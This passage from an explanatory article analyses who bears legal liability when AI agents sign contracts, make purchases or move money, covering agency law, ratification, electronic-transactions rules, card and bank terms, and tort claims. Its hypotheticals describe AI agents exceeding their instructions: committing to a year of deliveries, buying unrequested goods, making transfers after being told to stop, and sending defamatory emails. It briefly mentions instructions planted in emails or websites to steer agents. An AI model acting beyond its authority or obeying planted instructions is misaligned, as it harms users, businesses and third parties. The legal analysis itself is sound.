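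PolicyRisk's *Breach Warranty of Authority* reproduces a Guam statute that sets the damages at what the third party could have "recovered and collected from the principal", plus reasonable legal costs. If the supplier expected a $4,000 profit and spent $1,000 on suing the shop, the buyer would owe $5,000. If the shop could have paid only $500, the buyer would owe $1,500, because the buyer's promise covered authority to act for the shop but not the shop's ability to pay.

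An AI agent can't pay either claim, so the loss stays with the owner or the supplier unless one of them can recover it from a company behind the software. If a court found that the provider was the owner's legal agent, the provider would be liable for both claims and could probably pay them. But it could avoid the warranty claim by telling suppliers that it doesn't vouch for the AI agent's authority, and its terms of service might limit what it owed the owner.

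### Accepting the contract afterwards

Even if the contract didn't bind the shop at first, the owner could later make it binding by ratifying it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires the principal to make a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of all relevant events. The principal can do this without saying anything. According to Page's *The Law of Contracts*, an old American treatise, someone who keeps the benefits of an unauthorised contract while knowing the material facts has ratified it. Lexplug's *Lemley v. Lemley* describes a client who said that her lawyer had settled without authority. The court didn't need to decide whether he had authority, because she knew the main terms and had accepted the benefits of the other side's performance.

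Suppose the first $1,500 delivery arrives at the bicycle shop, and the owner shelves the boxes and pays the bill without having read the contract. The owner has to pay for those tubes but hasn't ratified the other eleven deliveries, because nothing shows that the owner knew about them. An invoice marked "delivery 1 of 12" would weaken this defence. According to a legal textbook on the website Chest of Books, a principal can't take the benefits while remaining in "wilful ignorance" of facts they know they are ignoring. That applies to an owner who noticed the words and decided not to ask about them. An owner who never looked at the invoice has a better argument, but it would fail after several deliveries.

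Once the owner learns of the contract, they should object promptly and stop accepting deliveries. A principal can't split a transaction and keep only the benefits, according to a case quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*. If the supplier gave a 20% discount in return for the year's commitment, the owner can't claim the discount on the first delivery and refuse the rest.

The supplier may have relied on the owner's apparent acceptance, perhaps by buying a year's stock after receiving the first payment. Page allows a principal to undo a ratification made without full knowledge, but perhaps not against people who have acted on it in good faith.

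These rules also determine whether approval after the fact counts. If an AI agent signs the contract for a year of deliveries and then displays only "Order placed: inner tubes, $1,500", an owner who taps "OK" hasn't ratified the contract. "I accept whatever the agent has done" is probably too vague, because it doesn't show which act the owner had in mind.

It isn't certain that anyone can ratify a program's act. The American Law Institute reports that a federal appeals court, in a case about an advertising text message, held that companies couldn't ratify the conduct of a firm that neither was their agent nor claimed to be. An AI agent that signs in the shop's name does claim to act for the shop, but under the Restatement only a person can be an agent. This may not matter much in practice, because a court could treat an owner who knowingly uses the goods as having personally accepted the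 supplier's offer.

### When programs make the contract

Laws on automated contracts long predate language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no human knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, but add that artificial intelligence might one day require courts to reconsider.

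One of the Act's two rules on errors covers checks that the parties have agreed on. Suppose the shop and its supplier have agreed that the supplier will phone about any order above $2,000. If the supplier doesn't call, and the call would have revealed a mistake in the order, the shop can avoid the consequences if it followed the procedure itself. A small business can therefore protect itself by agreeing on a simple check with its regular suppliers.

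The other rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. If the owner types 1,000 instead of 100 on the supplier's automated order page, and the page gives no chance to prevent or correct the error, the owner can escape the order. To do so, they must notify the supplier promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The supplier can't exclude this rule by contract, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen. An owner whose own AI agent makes the mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake instead, because the rule covers only errors that individuals make in dealing with the supplier's program.

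The Singapore courts had to apply this law to two trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2*. In April 2017, Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange lost its connection to outside price data. Its software treated two customers as having too little collateral and automatically bought ether, a digital currency, to close their positions. The only seller left was a program run by the trading firm B2C2, which charged 10 bitcoin for each ether, about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

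A court could have set this bargain aside if two people had made it and the seller had known that the buyer was mistaken about a term. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when market data ran out, and he hadn't been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

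The dissenting judge's test is better suited to AI agents. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price, but a language model's developers have no view on how many inner tubes a shop should order. If courts looked only at the developers' knowledge, they would almost always find that nobody knew of a mistake, even when the terms were absurd. The test might still not help the bicycle shop, though. A price 250 times too high is plainly a mistake, but a shop that orders three times its normal amount may be planning to expand.

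International rules also start by holding users responsible. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), lets the parties agree on whose action it is when an automated system acts. If they haven't agreed, the law treats the action as that of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other side can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. A seller who hid instructions to AI agents on its website therefore couldn't rely on the resulting purchase. A seller who simply made a bad offer might be able to, because a user can reasonably expect an AI agent to accept a bad offer sometimes. The model law takes effect only in countries that enact it.

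The European Law Institute, a research organisation, has proposed model rules for digital assistants that shop for consumers. These too treat an assistant's contracts as the consumer's, but consumers keep the protections they would have had if they had shopped themselves, and suppliers of assistants must disclose conflicts of interest. In the EU, someone who buys online can normally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, which would deal with many unwanted purchases. This right doesn't cover some purchases, such as hotel bookings for particular dates, or any purchases by businesses.

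### Disputing a payment

Most consumers who lose money because of an AI agent will complain to their bank or card company before they consider suing. American law treats credit cards and debit cards differently, so who bears the loss can depend on which type the agent used.

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. A cardholder who lends the card will have difficulty showing that the use was unauthorised. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, Robert Martin let a business associate use his card and told him not to charge more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and Martin was liable for it because he had chosen to lend the card.

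An AI agent that has its user's card and orders a shirt when told only to look for one resembles Martin's associate. The user has a stronger case if they never gave the agent the card and it found the number in an old email. But both arguments assume a court would treat the software as somebody other than the cardholder. If the agent is just the cardholder's tool, the cardholder made the purchase, and the $50 limit does not apply.

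Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. Colliander (2026) explains in *Bankerna* that a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. If the customer gave someone else access to the account, the protection doesn't cover that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If it does, a user who tells the agent on Monday to stop making transfers may still be liable for one it makes on Tuesday if the user hasn't told the bank.

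Customers can also dispute a credit card charge if the seller doesn't deliver what it agreed to, but this won't help when the agent misunderstood the task. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the payments and the sellers delivered what the agent ordered, so neither the family nor the sellers did anything wrong.

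### The banks' new terms

In autumn 2026, large American banks began stating in writing that customers would bear these losses. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on October 27. Citi and PNC followed in November, and Citizens notified its customers by email. According to Colliander, Citi's customers are responsible even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. Citi's terms don't apply to the bank's own AI agents.

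Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Colliander reports that the terms, in force since November 24, also cover agents that exceed their authority. Customers must revoke an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. The bank says it can't always see when access is revoked outside its own systems. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what would happen if a customer could prove they had ordered the agent to stop but it carried on.

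Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for everything their human delegates do, including transactions they "did not want or intend." This is reasonable because a bank can't know what a customer told a relative, and the law has long let banks rely on the limits they were given. Core2Learn's *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes a company whose accountant stole from it for years by writing cheques to himself. A court rejected the company's negligence claim against the bank because the cheques were within the limits on the signature cards.

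But that company could at least set limits with its bank. Wells Fargo also offers tools for restricting what a human delegate can do. An AI agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's access, and the bank has no record of a narrower limit to check. If banks offered separate logins for AI agents, each with a spending cap, it would be fairer to hold customers to the caps they chose.

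The banks' terms apply only as far as the law permits, as both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge. Banks can't use a contract to remove a consumer's rights under the statute behind Regulation E. If a thief steals login details from an AI company and empties an account, the customer has a good argument that they gave access to the agent, not to the thief, whatever Citi's terms say. The outcome is harder to predict if a thief plants an instruction in an email and the customer's own agent makes the transfer, because the customer did give that agent access.

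The owner of the bicycle shop has less protection. Regulation E covers only personal accounts, and *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the bank's agreement, whose liability rules "do not apply to business accounts". The $50 limit for credit cards also covers business cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. A small shop is therefore generally safer giving its agent a credit card than access to its bank account.

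California is examining whether banks' terms unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). At an industry conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, as reported in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). American Express is the only card company that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*.

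Bank of America is restricting AI agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, adds that lenders have a commercial worry, because agents could move customers' idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. The question of liability is still real, but the banks' commercial interest is a reason not to let them settle it alone.

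Wagman proposes that the industry decide in advance who pays, based on who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Rasmusen used the same test for human agents. When card companies introduced chips, they made the party that hadn't adopted the technology pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. A similar rule for AI agents could put the loss from an oversized order on whichever company failed to send or check the user's limits. But AI labs, payment companies and shopping platforms are writing the technical standards, and Wagman points out that each would prefer somebody else to pay.

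### Harm to people outside the contract

Suppose the owner asks the AI agent to promote a spring sale, and the agent emails 500 people that a rival shop sells stolen bicycles. The rival has no contract with anyone involved, so its claim depends on tort law, which covers wrongs such as defamation and negligence.

If an employee had written the email as part of their job, the shop would be vicariously liable, meaning it would have to pay for the employee's wrong even if the owner had been careful. The doctrine applies to employees and some other agents, and software is neither. A court might extend it to AI agents, since the shop profits from the software much as it would from an employee. If it did not, the rival might have to prove that the owner was careless, for instance in letting the agent contact the public without review.

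In California, the owner can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A law in force since January 2026 bars that defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The law doesn't create a new claim, so the rival would still have to show that the owner or the provider did something they are legally responsible for.

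The provider may be directly liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied employers with screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to also argue that an AI agent is defectively designed if it doesn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. A court would then ask whether a safer design was feasible. As approval checkpoints become common, providers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have included one.

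American product liability mostly compensates injuries and damage to property, so it wouldn't ordinarily cover losses from a bad contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar limit. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms.

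The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If a defective AI agent deleted a family's wedding photographs, the family could therefore claim the cost of recovering them. The bicycle shop couldn't claim for its inner tubes, because the directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

For a loss like the shop's, the contract with the provider usually matters more than any of these laws. Frankfurt Kurnit expects businesses to demand that vendors compensate them for unauthorised acts by AI agents, and expects vendors to limit damages and require human oversight. A large company can negotiate, but a shop owner has to accept the standard terms. If those terms cap the provider's liability at the annual subscription fee of $240, the owner can recover at most 2% of a $12,000 loss. If they also require the owner to review every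 contract, the provider can argue that the owner broke the agreement by relying on the agent, even though the provider sold it for that purpose.

### Four versions of the inner-tube contract

The table compares what would probably happen to the bicycle shop in the United States if the contract became binding as soon as the agent accepted it. It assumes that the owner objected as soon as they discovered the contract, and so did not ratify it.

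| What happened | If the agent is the owner's tool | If agency law applies | The owner's claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no checkpoint | The shop must honour the contract | The shop probably escapes, because four small orders don't show authority for a year's commitment | Weak if the owner switched the checkpoint off, stronger if the product had none |
| The owner approved a "payment of $1,500" | The shop must honour the contract | The owner approved one payment, not a year's contract, but the shop is liable if the supplier received a confirmation that appeared to cover the whole contract | Strong, because the provider's software wrote the misleading request |
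| The owner required approval, but the checkpoint failed | The shop must honour the contract | The shop probably escapes, as it would with no checkpoint | Strong, because the product didn't do what the provider had promised |
| The supplier knew that long contracts needed the owner's approval | The shop has a good chance of escaping, because the supplier knew that the owner hadn't agreed | The shop escapes | Seldom needed, except for legal costs |

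A court's choice between the tool theory and agency law can therefore matter more than whether the agent had a checkpoint. Under the tool theory, the contract binds the owner in all of the first three versions, so a careful owner whose checkpoint failed has no better defense against the supplier than an owner who never had one. The owner's care helps only in the claim against the provider, which may be worth $240.

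The total loss also depends on who bears it. If the shop is held to the contract, its owner is left with $12,000 worth of tubes that the shop can't use. If the shop is let out, the supplier can sell the tubes to other shops and loses only its profit on them, perhaps $3,000. This is a good reason to let the shop out when the supplier could easily have checked. It wouldn't justify letting every dissatisfied customer out, because suppliers would respond by charging more or refusing orders from AI agents.

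### Real approval or a recorded click

An approval can protect the principal from a bad decision, but it can also protect the provider if the principal later disputes that decision in court. The provider will produce a log showing that the principal tapped "yes" at 9:14, and the principal will have to explain why that tap shouldn't count.

Suppose the law put the whole loss on anyone who had clicked to approve. In the invented figures for the inner-tube contract, there was a 10% chance that an informed owner would refuse it, and the owner would miss the problem 90% of the time with the poor request and 40% with the good one. The owner's expected loss would be 0.10 × 0.9 × $12,000 = $1,080 with the poor request and 0.10 × 0.4 × $12,000 = $480 with the good one. But the provider would pay nothing in either case, so it would have no financial reason to write the good request. It might prefer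 the poor one, because customers like short messages.

Now suppose a click counted as approval only of facts the request had clearly displayed. The poor request didn't mention the twelve-month term, so the provider would face the expected loss of $1,080. With the good request, the owner would bear the remaining $480. The provider would then have a reason to describe the contract properly, and the owner a reason to read the description.

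The law of ratification already works roughly this way, since it requires the principal to know the material facts. So does the idea that a principal's approval gives authority only for what the principal approved. The banks' terms do the opposite, treating an AI agent's instruction as the customer's own decision whether or not the customer approved anything. A provider's contract would also do the opposite if it required "human oversight" without specifying what the human must be able to see.

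Providers could respond to a stricter rule by displaying everything. A request with 40 pages of terms would mention the twelve months somewhere, but the owner would be unlikely to read it on a phone. Courts would therefore need to ask whether an ordinary user would have noticed the important facts. Providers can measure this by including a few plainly bad contracts among the requests and counting how many users approve them. A provider that found nine in ten users approved such a contract could hardly argue that a tap on the same screen proved informed consent.

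Such a rule would still not cover purchases that nobody approves individually. OpenAI's Wallet requires a human to approve each purchase, but Wagman thinks this won't last, because an agent that needs approval every time is only "a faster checkout button". If users approve an instruction instead, there will be no approval of the specific purchase to dispute, and a court will have to decide whether the agent interpreted the instruction reasonably. The provider is then the obvious party to pay for an unreasonable interpretation, because it built the software that misread the instruction and can spread the cost over millions of customers. The user should pay for a reasonable interpretation, even if they wanted something else, just as the manager had to accept $150 for the overnight courier.
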